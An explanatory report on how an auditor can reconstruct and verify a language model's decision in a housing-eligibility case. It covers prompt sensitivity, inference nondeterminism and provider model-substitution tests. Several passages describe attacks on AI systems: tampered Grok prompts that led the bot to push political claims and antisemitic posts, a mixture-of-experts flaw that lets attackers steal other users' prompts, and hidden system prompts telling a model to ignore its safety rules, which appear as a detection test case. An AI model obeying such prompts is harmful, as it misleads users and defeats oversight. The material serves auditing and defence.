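For most inputs, a trivial change doesn't alter the answer. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, had nine leading models classify texts, for example as safe or unsafe. The researchers then repeated the request, added a random string to the system prompt, or swapped the order of two arguments. Averaged over these three tests, each model changed between 2% and 9% of its verdicts. The researchers chose items that models were likely to be uncertain about, so the rate for routine cases is probably lower.

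Models differ a lot in how much the order of answer options affects their choices. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) asked each question twice, swapping the two answer options the second time. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20B changed its choice on 2.5% to 6.4% of questions, depending on the category. Laya, a smaller type of model built for making decisions, changed its choice on 22% to 33%. Another decision model, Von, never changed its choice, because its design makes the order of the options irrelevant.

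Answers that change with the order are also less likely to be right. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) had four models choose the better of two responses, in both orders. Choices that stayed the same matched the reference answer 60–69% of the time. When the choice changed, the one made in the first order matched only 47–51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. So if swapping two passages reverses the housing label, a person should look at the application again, whichever order the office used.

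Wording can matter more than order. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two prompt templates with the same meaning on ten questions and two models, with 20 runs each. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 question-model pairs. The sample is small, but it shows why an auditor shouldn't assume that a substitute system prompt is close enough. Resampling won't reveal the mistake. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models selected genes from identical data, and their selections varied with the prompt's wording even when each wording gave very stable results across repeated runs. An auditor with the wrong prompt could get "Eligible" 100 times out of 100 and wrongly conclude that the office had made up its result.

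Earlier messages can have the largest effect. In the Meta study, a single scripted objection to the model's first verdict changed 32% of GPT-5's verdicts and 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. If a housing officer had replied "are you sure?" before the model gave its final label, a record without that message would be badly misleading.

Text that has no bearing on the decision can also change it. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, gave eight models 24 everyday organisational decisions, each with a cautious option and a less cautious one. Without extra text, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the less cautious option about half the time. After it received accounts of defects, delays and other failures, it did so 0.5% of the time. Across all eight models, these accounts lowered the rate by an average of 25 percentage points, and accounts of things going well raised it by the same amount.

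Zheng and colleagues' second experiment had a single right answer, the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, so wrong choices couldn't be defended as sensible caution after reading about failures. In five open-weight models, adding reviews of features that weren't on the list, such as packaging, more than doubled the probability of choosing the wrong product. Praise for the wrong product raised that probability by 19 points and criticism of it raised it by 17, so mentioning the product mattered much more than what the review said about it.

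The housing auditor's reconstructed prompt should therefore include everything the search returned, not just the passages with relevant rules. If the search returned an article about fraud in housing applications, that article belongs in the prompt too. The office also can't assume that telling the model to treat the material critically removed its influence. When Zheng and colleagues gave models such an instruction, the effect of negative accounts shrank by about 37%, while the effect of positive ones grew slightly.

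The order of retrieved passages is one of the few missing details that an auditor can handle by trying every possibility. *Stable-RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on all 120 orders of five passages, including one with the correct answer. The answers varied substantially, even when that passage came first. Six passages have 720 orders, and each takes one pass through the model to score. If the refusal probability is between 95% and 99% for all 720, the auditor can ignore the order. If it ranges from 30% to 70%, the auditor should report the range. The same approach works for a missing date format or a choice between two template versions, but not for a missing system prompt, which could be almost anything.

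### The unauthorised changes to Grok's prompt

The housing office could hand over the system prompt it has on file, but that prompt may differ from the one that ran. In May 2025, the Grok bot on X began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. In February, Grok had briefly censored sources that said Musk and President Trump spread misinformation, and xAI had blamed that on an unapproved prompt change by an employee.

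Users could see that something had changed, but not which instruction had caused it. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* points out that xAI's statement was vague about the culprit and the technical details. xAI promised round-the-clock monitoring. According to IT-Online, the company also began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could review every change.

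xAI published prompt templates. In a copy of the Grok 3 template reposted in Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版,Chat、Search、DeepSearch 全功能通通带回家!* (2025), one line about searching the web appears unless a variable disables search, and the lines about memory appear only if another variable enables memory. To know what Grok received in a particular conversation, an outsider also needs the values of those variables and the contents of the memory.

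*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the July 4 weekend, xAI changed Grok's public instructions to tell it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Outsiders could read the new line, and Willison guessed at the time that this line and another in the published prompt had caused the problem.

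xAI's own investigation blamed different lines. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to other code, upstream of the bot, had added a set of outdated instructions to the prompt, and they stayed there for 16 hours. xAI looked for the cause with ablations, which means removing parts of the prompt and testing again. In the company's account, reproduced by Willison (2025), the responsible lines included one telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison found that this line had never appeared in the published prompts.

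Publishing the prompts therefore let people see one real change, but it also led them to suspect the wrong text and didn't let them check xAI's explanation. Some doubted that a prompt alone could be responsible, and Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that no small change to a system prompt would push other models into such behaviour. Outsiders could have settled this by running the ablations themselves, but only with both the weights and the prompt actually in use.

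Willison suggested that xAI update the public repository automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt, since its manual process was clearly inadequate. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index lists the repository's last update as December 2025, six months before the index stopped collecting evidence. In July 2026, xAI released the code of Grok Build, a coding tool, including its main system prompt. An auditor can inspect that prompt together with the code that uses it, which is better than having the prompt alone, but Grok Build is a different product from the bot on X.

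Auditors also need a record of what the model retrieved while answering. In July 2025, Grok 4 sometimes answered controversial questions by first searching X for Musk's opinions. xAI explained that the model reasoned it had no opinion of its own, so it looked for what Musk or the company had said. The posts it found may have determined the answer, but even a perfect copy of the system prompt would not have contained them.

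### What X's released code leaves out

The housing auditor has the weights but not the surrounding code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) had the opposite problem in their November 2026 audit of X, which had released much of the code that selects posts for users' timelines but not the models that the code depends on. X first published this code in 2023, and a major update in September 2025 added Grok to moderation and ranking. The repository has about 615,000 lines, too many to read from start to finish.

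Bekavac and Mayer therefore worked backwards from the result. They first used X's public statements to list components worth inspecting. Then they started from the code that assembles the timeline, kept only the components that this code can actually reach, and traced every signal upstream to whatever produces it. Each trail ended either inside the repository or at a "dead-end", something that the running code needs but the release doesn't contain. They sorted the components into four classes:

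- **Class I, fully inspectable.** The logic and its values are both public, as with the rule that drops posts older than 48 hours.
- **Class II, parameter-dependent.** The logic is public, but X sets the values elsewhere. For example, the code multiplies the score of a post by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow its author, but X may use another number in production.
- **Class III, interface only.** The code calls an outside service or model and uses what comes back, as it does with Grok's labels.
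- **Class IV, opaque.** The code contains only a name, as with an internal table of "evergreen" posts that get extra ways of reaching users.

A single post can pass through several of these classes. Bekavac and Mayer trace how the code scores a reply by a paying, "Blue-verified" user for a viewer who doesn't follow that user. The 48-hour rule is public. An external model then predicts 15 kinds of engagement, such as likes and reposts, and the code combines these predictions using weights that X hasn't disclosed. If X uses the default values, the code then multiplies the score by 0.75 twice, once because the post is a reply and once because the viewer doesn't follow its author, which leaves 56.25% of the original score. An outsider can reproduce that multiplication but can't compute the original score.

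The audit found 13 dead-ends in the code that runs. They include the two ranking models, the production values of 30 ranking weights (all zero in the public code), the definitions of Grok's labels, and the switches that determine whether the Grok components run. Without the step that checks what the running code can reach, another 36 references to missing parameters would also have looked like dead-ends, although they are in old code from 2023 that the current timeline no longer uses. A housing auditor who receives a folder of the office's prompts and scripts should expect the same problem, and ask which of them were in use on the day of the decision.

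Grok's labels are the closest parallel to the housing decision. When the feature is on, the code attaches 13 annotations to each post, including whether it is spam, violent or of low quality. Four filters can remove posts based on these labels, which are also used in ranking. X hasn't released the prompts or weights of the model that writes the labels. xAI released the weights of an older model, Grok-1, in March 2024, but an auditor can't assume that it wrote the labels in the 2025 system. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse the separate, rewritten repository that X published for its recommender in January 2026, so their 13 dead-ends describe only the earlier release.

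Grok labels each post once, and X caches the label and uses it in every later decision about that post. An auditor who ran the model again might get a different label. Bekavac and Mayer conclude that releasing the prompts and weights would move the labels from Class III to Class II without making them reproducible. That is a little too pessimistic, since some engines repeat their own runs exactly, but X would have had to use one when it created the labels. Otherwise the auditor needs the stored label. Similarly, if the housing office has one model summarise each application and a second model label the summary, the auditor needs the summary that the second model received, because a new one may leave out the sentence that led to the refusal.

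## Why reruns differ and how to make them identical

Even if the auditor of the housing decision has recovered every token of the prompt, the weights, the settings and the seed, a rerun can print a different label. The rounding mentioned in the first section makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions, and a busy server keeps changing that order.

### A sum that depends on its order

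Open-weight models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. The values it can represent are further apart for larger numbers. Between 8 and 16 they are 0.0625 apart, and the computer rounds any result that falls between two of them to the nearest one.

A computer that rounds after each addition can get different answers for 12 + 0.03 + 0.03, depending on the order in which it adds the numbers. Going from left to right, it rounds 12.03 down to 12, then adds the second 0.03 and gets 12 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.06, and then rounds 12.06 up to 12.0625. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Thinking Machines Lab, has a more extreme example. Its code adds four positive numbers and their negatives in 10,000 random orders. The total should be zero every time, but the computer returned 102 different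 totals.

GPUs reduce the problem by adding in 32-bit precision, where neighbouring values near 12 are about a millionth apart. They then round the total to bfloat16 when they store it, as Cankaya describes in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026). This rounding usually removes small differences, but occasionally it magnifies one. For example, 12.09375 is halfway between the neighbouring bfloat16 values 12.0625 and 12.125. If one order of additions gives 12.09374 and another gives 12.09376, the GPU stores the first as 12.0625 and the second as 12.125. The difference grows from 0.00002 to 0.0625, which is the whole gap between the two labels in the housing case. A model rounds like this many times in each layer, and each layer uses the previous layer's results.

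### Why the order changes

Some GPU operations, called atomic adds, combine the results of parallel threads in whatever order the threads finish. Language models rarely use these operations when generating text, even though differences between reruns are commonly attributed to them. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times, every result was identical to the last bit. Cankaya found an exception in some kernels for integer-quantised weights. One quantised version of Qwen3-8B gave different results on repeated runs with one vLLM kernel and identical results with another. If the housing office had used the first kernel, no record would let an auditor repeat the run exactly.

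The order of additions usually changes because the batch size changes. A server processes many requests together to keep the GPU busy, and its kernels divide up the work according to how many requests there are. *CoRun* illustrates this with a kernel that adds up rows of four numbers on two cores. If there is only one row, a, b, c, d, the kernel gives half of it to each core and then adds the two results, giving (a+b)+(c+d). If there are four rows, it gives each core whole rows and computes the same first row as ((a+b)+c)+d.

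Given the same requests in the same batches, the server would return the same bits every time. But users can't see or control what other requests arrive, so the output seems to them to vary at random. Standard engines lack batch invariance, the property that a request's output bits don't depend on which other requests the server processes with it. In Cankaya's tests, only the number of other requests affected the output, not their text.

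Three operations in a language model add up long lists of numbers. The simplest is RMSNorm, which rescales the d numbers that represent a token:

y_i = w_i · x_i / √((x_1² + … + x_d²) / d)

Only the sum of squares depends on the order of addition. In a large batch, each core handles whole tokens. If there are fewer tokens than cores, a fast kernel splits one token's sum between several cores to keep them all busy, which changes the order. A batch-invariant kernel can keep each token's sum on one core. This leaves some cores idle, but small batches finish quickly anyway.

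Most of the model's computation is matrix multiplication. Each number in the result is a sum of products, often thousands of them. The kernel, the GPU program that does the multiplication, divides the result into tiles and gives each core a tile. A result of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers has only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to occupy all 132 cores in one version of the H100, a common data-centre GPU. The kernel may therefore split each sum across several cores, which engineers call "Split-K". For small batches, it may also use a different hardware instruction, which adds the products in its own order.

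A batch-invariant kernel prevents both by using the same tile size and instruction for every batch. Thinking Machines Lab's version ran about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured a 63% loss of speed for the same lab's kernels on a matrix from Llama-3.1-8B, and in *CoRun* the worst matrix shape took 36 times as long. The slowdown depends heavily on matrix shape and kernel quality.

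Attention lets each token draw on the tokens before it. For every earlier token, the engine stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, in the "KV cache", and attention sums over all of them. The order of this sum can depend on how the engine has divided up the text. In chunked prefill, the engine processes a long prompt in pieces so that other requests can run in between. In prefix caching, it keeps the results for text that several requests share, such as the housing office's system prompt.

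Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a kernel that processes tokens in blocks of 32. A sequence of 128 tokens takes four blocks. If 80 of those tokens are already in the cache and the kernel processes cached and new tokens separately, it needs five blocks, three for the 80 cached tokens and two for the 48 new ones. An engine can avoid this difference by writing the new tokens into the cache first and then processing everything in one layout.

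Kernels also split long attention sums between cores. If a kernel divides 1,000 tokens into four equal groups of 250, the boundaries depend on the number of groups, which can vary between runs. If it always uses groups of 256, with the remaining 232 tokens in a final group, the boundaries stay the same.

A standard engine may use a different calculation for the second housing application of the morning than for the first, because processing the first left the system prompt in the cache.

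### How much the output changes

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". When the lab repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

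Xin and colleagues tested whether load also changes answers. With the temperature again at zero, they sent the 1,319 problems of GSM8K, a school mathematics test, to SGLang, another widely used engine, 8 at a time, 64 at a time and all at once. Across the three loads, the text from Qwen3-30B-A3B changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but its accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. For Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 problems and the final answer on 16. The outputs of commercial services vary too.

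Written reasons are more likely than one-word labels to differ between reruns, just as they are after a change of engine. Gond and colleagues compared runs of Llama-3.1-8B with and without other traffic, and usually found hundreds of identical tokens before the first difference. The texts then quickly diverged. If about 1% of positions are within 0.1 of a tie, as in the measurements described earlier, a 200-token reason contains about two places where rounding could plausibly change the wording.

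Because the housing label is a single token, it may also be protected from the effects of batch size. The model computes the label's logits as it finishes reading the prompt (the "prefill" stage), before it starts generating tokens one by one (the "decode" stage). In Cankaya's tests, batch size stopped affecting prefill once prompts exceeded about 4,000 tokens, because the choice of kernels stopped changing. An application with six retrieved passages could easily be that long. Chunking and caching could still affect the result, and the threshold may differ on other hardware.

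### One rounding step in the housing decision

The two housing logits, 12.125 for "Not eligible" and 12.0625 for "Eligible", are neighbouring bfloat16 values. If a different order of additions moves "Not eligible" down one step, or "Eligible" up one step, the two labels tie. If both happen, "Eligible" has the higher logit.

When two tokens tie for the highest score at temperature zero, SGLang's sampler picks the one with the lower number in the vocabulary, according to Gond and colleagues. The vocabulary's numbering, which has nothing to do with housing, would then determine the applicant's label.

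The office samples at temperature 1, where a tie between the logits lowers the probability of refusal from 51.6% to 50%. If the rerun uses the recorded seed, the label changes only when the random draw falls between those two values, which happens for about one seed in 64. A full reversal of the logits changes the label for about one seed in 32. For this application, a seeded draw is therefore less sensitive to rounding than greedy sampling is. That doesn't make it fairer, because the outcome then depends on an arbitrary seed.

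Neither order of additions is more correct than the other. Batch-invariant kernels would always use the same order, so the applicant would get the same label every time, but the model's scores for the two labels would still be almost equal.

### Experts, several GPUs and software versions

Some models, including Qwen3-235B, are "mixture-of-experts" models. Their layers contain many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Some designs limit how many tokens an expert accepts. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) gives the limit as

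B_e = round(k · C · B · T / n)

where n is the number of experts, k the number each token uses, B the number of requests, T the number of tokens in each, and C a factor that leaves some slack. With 8 experts, 2 per token, 4 requests of 100 tokens and C = 1, each expert accepts 100 tokens. If the router sends 130 tokens to the same expert, that expert has to discard 30 of them, as *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) describes. The token with the applicant's income could be among them.

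This is a much bigger change than a rounding error, and the text of other people's requests can cause it. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) shows that an attacker can exploit this link between requests. Batch-invariant kernels don't prevent it, because the calculation itself depends on the other requests. Not every engine drops tokens, though. Cankaya ran several mixture-of-experts models on vLLM and got identical results on repeated runs, so an auditor should ask whether the office's engine enforced a limit. Requests can also affect each other on engines that use 8-bit numbers. Xin and colleagues note that some of these engines compute one scaling factor for the whole batch, so a large value in one request changes the rounding in all the others.

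Large models often need several GPUs. In tensor parallelism, each of C GPUs holds a slice of every weight matrix, and for some matrices the GPUs have to add up their partial results:

XW = X_1W_1 + X_2W_2 + … + X_CW_C

Changing the number of GPUs regroups this sum. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, ran competition mathematics problems on Qwen3-8B with a fixed seed in 12 configurations, combining four GPU counts with three batch sizes. Each problem got 12 different outputs. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the average to 7.87 different outputs per problem. An auditor with one GPU therefore probably won't match the output of an office that used four. Pipeline parallelism, which gives each GPU different layers, doesn't cause this problem because it leaves the sums intact.

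Results also depend on the GPU and its software. Cankaya explains that NVIDIA GPU generations differ in how their circuits group additions and how they approximate functions such as exponentials. Separate cards of the same GPU model gave identical results. Updating CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU software, from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed an AI model's internal values by 1–5%, while updating from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing.

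The effects of these causes add up. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* summarises an earlier study that varied the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size. In that study, with greedy sampling, accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens.

### Ways to make the output repeatable

The simplest remedy is to process one request at a time with prefix caching turned off. Gond and colleagues reject this for general use because batching lets a server handle many users at a reasonable cost. But a housing office might label only a few hundred applications a day, and a one-word label takes a single pass through the model, so the office could probably process them one by one.

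Another option is to run the whole model at higher precision. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example of a sum whose result changes with the order of addition in bfloat16 but not in 32-bit precision. Using 32 bits makes most differences far too small to change a token, but it doesn't remove them, and it doubles the memory the weights need. It also can't reproduce an old bfloat16 run, though an auditor could still use it to estimate which label the weights make most likely when there is very little rounding.

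Batch-invariant kernels were the first method for operators who want both batching and identical bits. When Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-8B for 1,000 short texts, the standard version of vLLM took 26 seconds, the first batch-invariant version took 55, and an improved one took 42. Both vLLM and SGLang now have a built-in batch-invariant mode. Xin and colleagues found that these modes take between 1.67 and 10.3 times the normal time per output token, depending on the engine, model and workload. If one request needs the slower kernels, the whole batch has to use them. In a test by Gond and colleagues, 11 ordinary requests together produced 931 tokens per second, and making one of them deterministic cut that to 415.

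Better kernels may remove most of this overhead. DeepSeek-V4, a recent open-weight model, has two attention kernels for the decode stage. Qin, Du and colleagues explain in *Vosti* (2026) that one kernel runs each sequence on a single core, and the other splits a sequence across several cores when some would otherwise be idle. Both add in the same order, so the engine can switch between them and the output stays identical bit for bit. Cankaya reports that DeepSeek describes the overhead as negligible for decoding and minimal across all its kernels.

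Detent, the system built by Xin and colleagues, keeps the fast kernels but stops traffic from changing which ones the engine uses. Many of these kernels are batch-invariant individually. Detent analyses the code that selects kernels and finds the fewest values it has to fix, which is six for Llama-3.1-70B and nine for Qwen3-30B-A3B. It then tunes those values for the traffic the operator expects. Generating an output token takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal.

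The overhead is low only when the tuning suits the workload. In one test, processing long documents took more than four times as long with values tuned for short chats as with values tuned for documents. Retuning fixes that but can also change the output, so an auditor needs the values used when the decision was made, which are the T in the formula from the first section.

LLM-42 uses another approach, which Gond and colleagues call "decode, verify, rollback". The server first generates a few dozen tokens with its ordinary fast kernels. It then runs them through the model again in one pass of fixed size, which keeps the order of additions the same. If every token matches, the server releases them to the user. At the first mismatch, it takes the token from the second pass, discards everything after it and continues from there. It also replaces the cached keys and values with those from the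 second pass, because the original ones could carry rounding differences forward.

Checking longer stretches at once is more efficient, but a mismatch then wastes more work. The server had to regenerate 7% of tokens when it checked 32 at a time and 46% when it checked 256. The operator can turn the method on for individual requests, which would suit a provider that serves the housing office alongside customers who don't care about audits. In the test with 11 requests, making one deterministic reduced the speed only from 931 to 911 tokens per second. A one-word label would need no verification, because LLM-42 already processes prompts in a repeatable way.

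Studies differ on how fast LLM-42 is when every request must be deterministic. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's built-in mode on most workloads, while *CoRun* found it slower than vLLM's. One likely reason is that the built-in modes have improved. Xin and colleagues measured SGLang's at 1.76 times its earlier speed. The type of model also matters. In the *CoRun* tests, LLM-42 rejected 24% of its fast tokens on Qwen3-32B and 45% on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model of similar size. A small rounding difference may make the router select different experts.

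CoRun uses padding to keep the batch size fixed while it generates tokens. This works because most fast kernels give a request the same result at any position in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. CoRun processes each prompt alone, then generates tokens in batches of exactly 256, filling empty places with dummy tokens. In its tests, it processed 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but with only one active request it was slower than that mode once the padded batch exceeded 64. It would suit an office that saves up its applications and has the model write a reason for each one overnight, but not one that handles them as they arrive.

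An auditor with a different number of GPUs than the original run used can use TBIK, a method from Zhang and colleagues. It always adds partial results in the same tree, for example (t_1 + t_2) + (t_3 + t_4). One GPU can compute the whole tree, or two GPUs can compute one bracket each, and the result is the same. Combined with batch-invariant kernels, TBIK reduced the 12 different outputs to one, but the combination increased response time by 22% to 63%.

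The table compares these methods and the Vosti engine described below. The studies used different models, workloads and baselines, so the overhead figures are only a rough guide.

| Method | How it fixes the order of additions | Reported cost | What must stay the same, besides the GPU model and software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in modes of vLLM and SGLang | One cautious kernel for each operation | 1.67–10.3 times normal latency | Number of GPUs |
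| DeepSeek-V4's kernels | Different kernels that add in the same order | Minimal, according to DeepSeek | Number of GPUs |
| Detent | Fast kernels, with the choice between them fixed | 1.04–1.17 times normal latency | Number of GPUs and the tuned values |
| LLM-42 | A second pass of fixed size checks the tokens | About 2% less output when 1 request in 11 needs it | Number of GPUs and the size of the second pass |
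| CoRun | Prompts run alone, then batches of fixed size | 15–324% more output than vLLM's built-in mode | Number of GPUs and the padded batch size |
| TBIK | The same tree of additions on any number of GPUs | 22–63% more latency | Nothing further |
| Vosti | Fixed kernels, with a formal proof | 1.36–3.19 times the decoding speed of vLLM's built-in modes | It runs on one GPU only |

### When a deterministic mode isn't deterministic

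An operator who turns on a deterministic mode may still get different results. Qin and colleagues tested the built-in modes by changing the batch, the chunk size, the split between prefill and decode, and the contents of the cache. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode matched in all 784 comparisons. On Gemma3-4B, the same mode with the same attention software matched in only 193 of 296 batch comparisons and in none of the 90 chunking comparisons. One cause is that many of Gemma's layers attend only to a limited window of recent tokens. How the kernel handles this window depends on the longest sequence in the batch, so another user's long document can change the calculation.

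Random sampling can also make reruns differ. Xin and colleagues tested SGLang's deterministic mode with fixed seeds, which is how the housing office would need to use it. The output stayed the same when every request in the batch sampled with a temperature, but it changed in all 20 tests where one other request used greedy sampling or top-p.

Qin and colleagues don't regard the mismatches they found as necessarily bugs, because nobody had specified exactly what a deterministic engine should do. Under their definition, for a fixed model and setup, two requests with the same prompt and sampler state must get bitwise identical logits, and identical tokens at every position both requests reach. This must hold regardless of what else the server is doing or what is in its cache.

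They then built an engine, Vosti, and proved that it meets this definition. The proof shows that scheduling and caching never change the inputs a kernel receives for a given request, and that each kernel applies the same operations to those inputs in the same order. Vosti's outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. The proof is about 65,000 lines long, for an engine of 14,000 lines, and it relies on the GPU and the compiler working as expected.

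Even a complete proof of this kind doesn't show whether the answers are right. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that always returned zeros would satisfy their definition.

### Rerunning on a different GPU

None of the methods in the table guarantees identical bits on a different model of GPU. *CoRun* and Vosti explicitly exclude this case. Zhang and colleagues tested TBIK on two types of GPU, but compared results only within each type. Software can choose how to combine large blocks of additions, but the chip fixes the order of additions inside the smallest blocks.

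An auditor's most practical option is to rent the same model of GPU that the operator used. Alternatively, the operator can plan ahead by using ReproFuse, the system in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, which gives identical results on different GPU architectures. ReproFuse avoids chip-specific circuits and uses only a standard operation, a multiplication and an addition with a single rounding, that all compliant chips round the same way. This helps only if the operator was already using ReproFuse when it made the decision.

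Cankaya's method for runs on ordinary engines requires a record of the GPU model, the exact weights, the way the model was spread over GPUs, the software versions, and the batch size at every step, which adds one number per token. If the engine mixes prefill and decode in the same step, the record must also include each request's stage and length. With this information, an auditor can recreate the original order of additions on the same hardware, or imitate the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor.

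Cankaya built such an emulator and tested it on Qwen3-4B. For the feed-forward blocks, which are roughly half of each layer's design, it matched every stored value from four types of NVIDIA GPU. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or other manufacturers' chips, and it needs a separate profile for each type of GPU.

Emulation is slow, but auditing one decision requires very little computation. A pass through a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so reading a 4,000-token housing application with Qwen3-4B takes about 32 trillion operations. By Cankaya's estimates, a large server processor would need about two seconds to do them, and at least ten times as long if it also had to imitate the GPU's rounding.

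The office would need to have recorded its batch sizes, though, and standard logs of prompts and outputs don't include them. If the batch sizes are missing and the engine wasn't batch-invariant, the auditor can try the plausible sizes one by one or use a check that tolerates small numerical differences.

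## Checking whether the claimed model produced the recorded output

An auditor who can't reproduce the housing decision bit for bit can still check whether the recorded label fits the model the office names. The check has to tolerate rounding differences but detect a different model, a version of the same model that costs less to run, or a label changed afterwards. Suppose also that the office pays a provider to run the model, so it knows only the model's name.

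### What a model name leaves open

The provider decides what to run in response to an API request, regardless of the model name in the request. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out that a request may also pass through resellers and aggregators, which choose among dozens of deployments. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists ways a provider can save money while keeping the same model name: switching to a smaller model when traffic is heavy, skipping layers, using fewer experts, shortening the context, or returning a stored answer to a similar earlier request.

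A provider can also quantise the model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. A 4-bit format has only 16 possible values. If those values run from −0.7 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.1. Real formats choose the steps separately for each small group of weights. For a model with 8 billion parameters, going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory for the weights from 16 gigabytes to about 4, but slightly changes nearly every weight. The provider can also leave the weights unchanged and quantise only the KV cache. Quantisation is a legitimate technique, and some providers announce it.

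Providers also make mistakes. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) reports that the Kimi K2 model performed inconsistently across the companies hosting it, and presents a public test for comparing them. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of these companies reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference implementation. This figure is based on coarse statistics about tool calls, so it doesn't mean a third of the answers were wrong.

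Some of the failures came from chat templates, as described earlier. Moonshot's later Kimi post, *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode. The company still found widespread differences between its service and other providers', and concluded that quality becomes harder to control as more companies host the same weights.

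Some faults affect only some requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three bugs that overlapped that summer. In one of them, from August 5, the company's software sent about 0.8% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for a much longer context. A routine change to load balancing then raised that share to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted. The routing was "sticky", so after one message went to the wrong server, the same person's follow-up messages were likely to go there too.

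The second bug made very unlikely tokens probable, so a few English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters. The third bug sometimes dropped the most probable token during the step that finds the most probable ones. In the housing case, this bug would remove "Not eligible" and leave "Eligible". It would do more harm in a clear case, because an applicant whom the model rated "Eligible" with 99% probability would be refused.

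This third bug appeared only with certain batch sizes, and its behaviour could change when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic's usual evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, which a model that prints only a one-word label cannot do.

### Testing a provider as a whole

Anyone who has the weights can send a provider some prompts, run the same prompts locally, and compare the two sets of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample test, a standard statistical method for deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution. They measure the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where both have the same token. They then compute a distance between the local answers, A, and the provider's answers, B:

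distance = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

If both sets come from the same distribution, the expected distance is zero. For a one-word label, if the local model refuses with probability p and the provider's with probability q, the distance is 2(p − q)². With p at 51.6% and q at 40%, it is about 0.027. Real samples differ by chance even when the distributions match, so the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and checks how often the shuffled sets are at least as far apart as the originals.

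With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. One company's version of Llama-3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The services have changed since then.

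Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one answer from the provider for each prompt. The auditor generates 100 answers locally and scores all 101 by how far down the local model's list of likely tokens their tokens are, on average (using the logarithm of each position). The provider's answer then gets a rank between 0 and 1:

r = (L + U · E) / 100

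L is the number of local answers with a lower score, E is the number with the same score, and U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the provider runs the same model with the same settings, the rank r is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If the ranks from 100 prompts cluster in one part of that range, the model or its settings differ. The prompts can be ordinary user questions, which makes it harder for a provider to recognise the test and send its prompts to a better model.

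To imitate a provider that cheats on only some requests, Zhu and colleagues varied the share of answers that came from a substitute and averaged the detection rate over all shares from 0 to 100%. The average detection rates were 39%, 59% and 64% for three models quantised to 4 bits. For two of the same models at 8 bits, they were about 5%, the test's false alarm rate. The test detected hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules much more often, at a rate of 86% or more.

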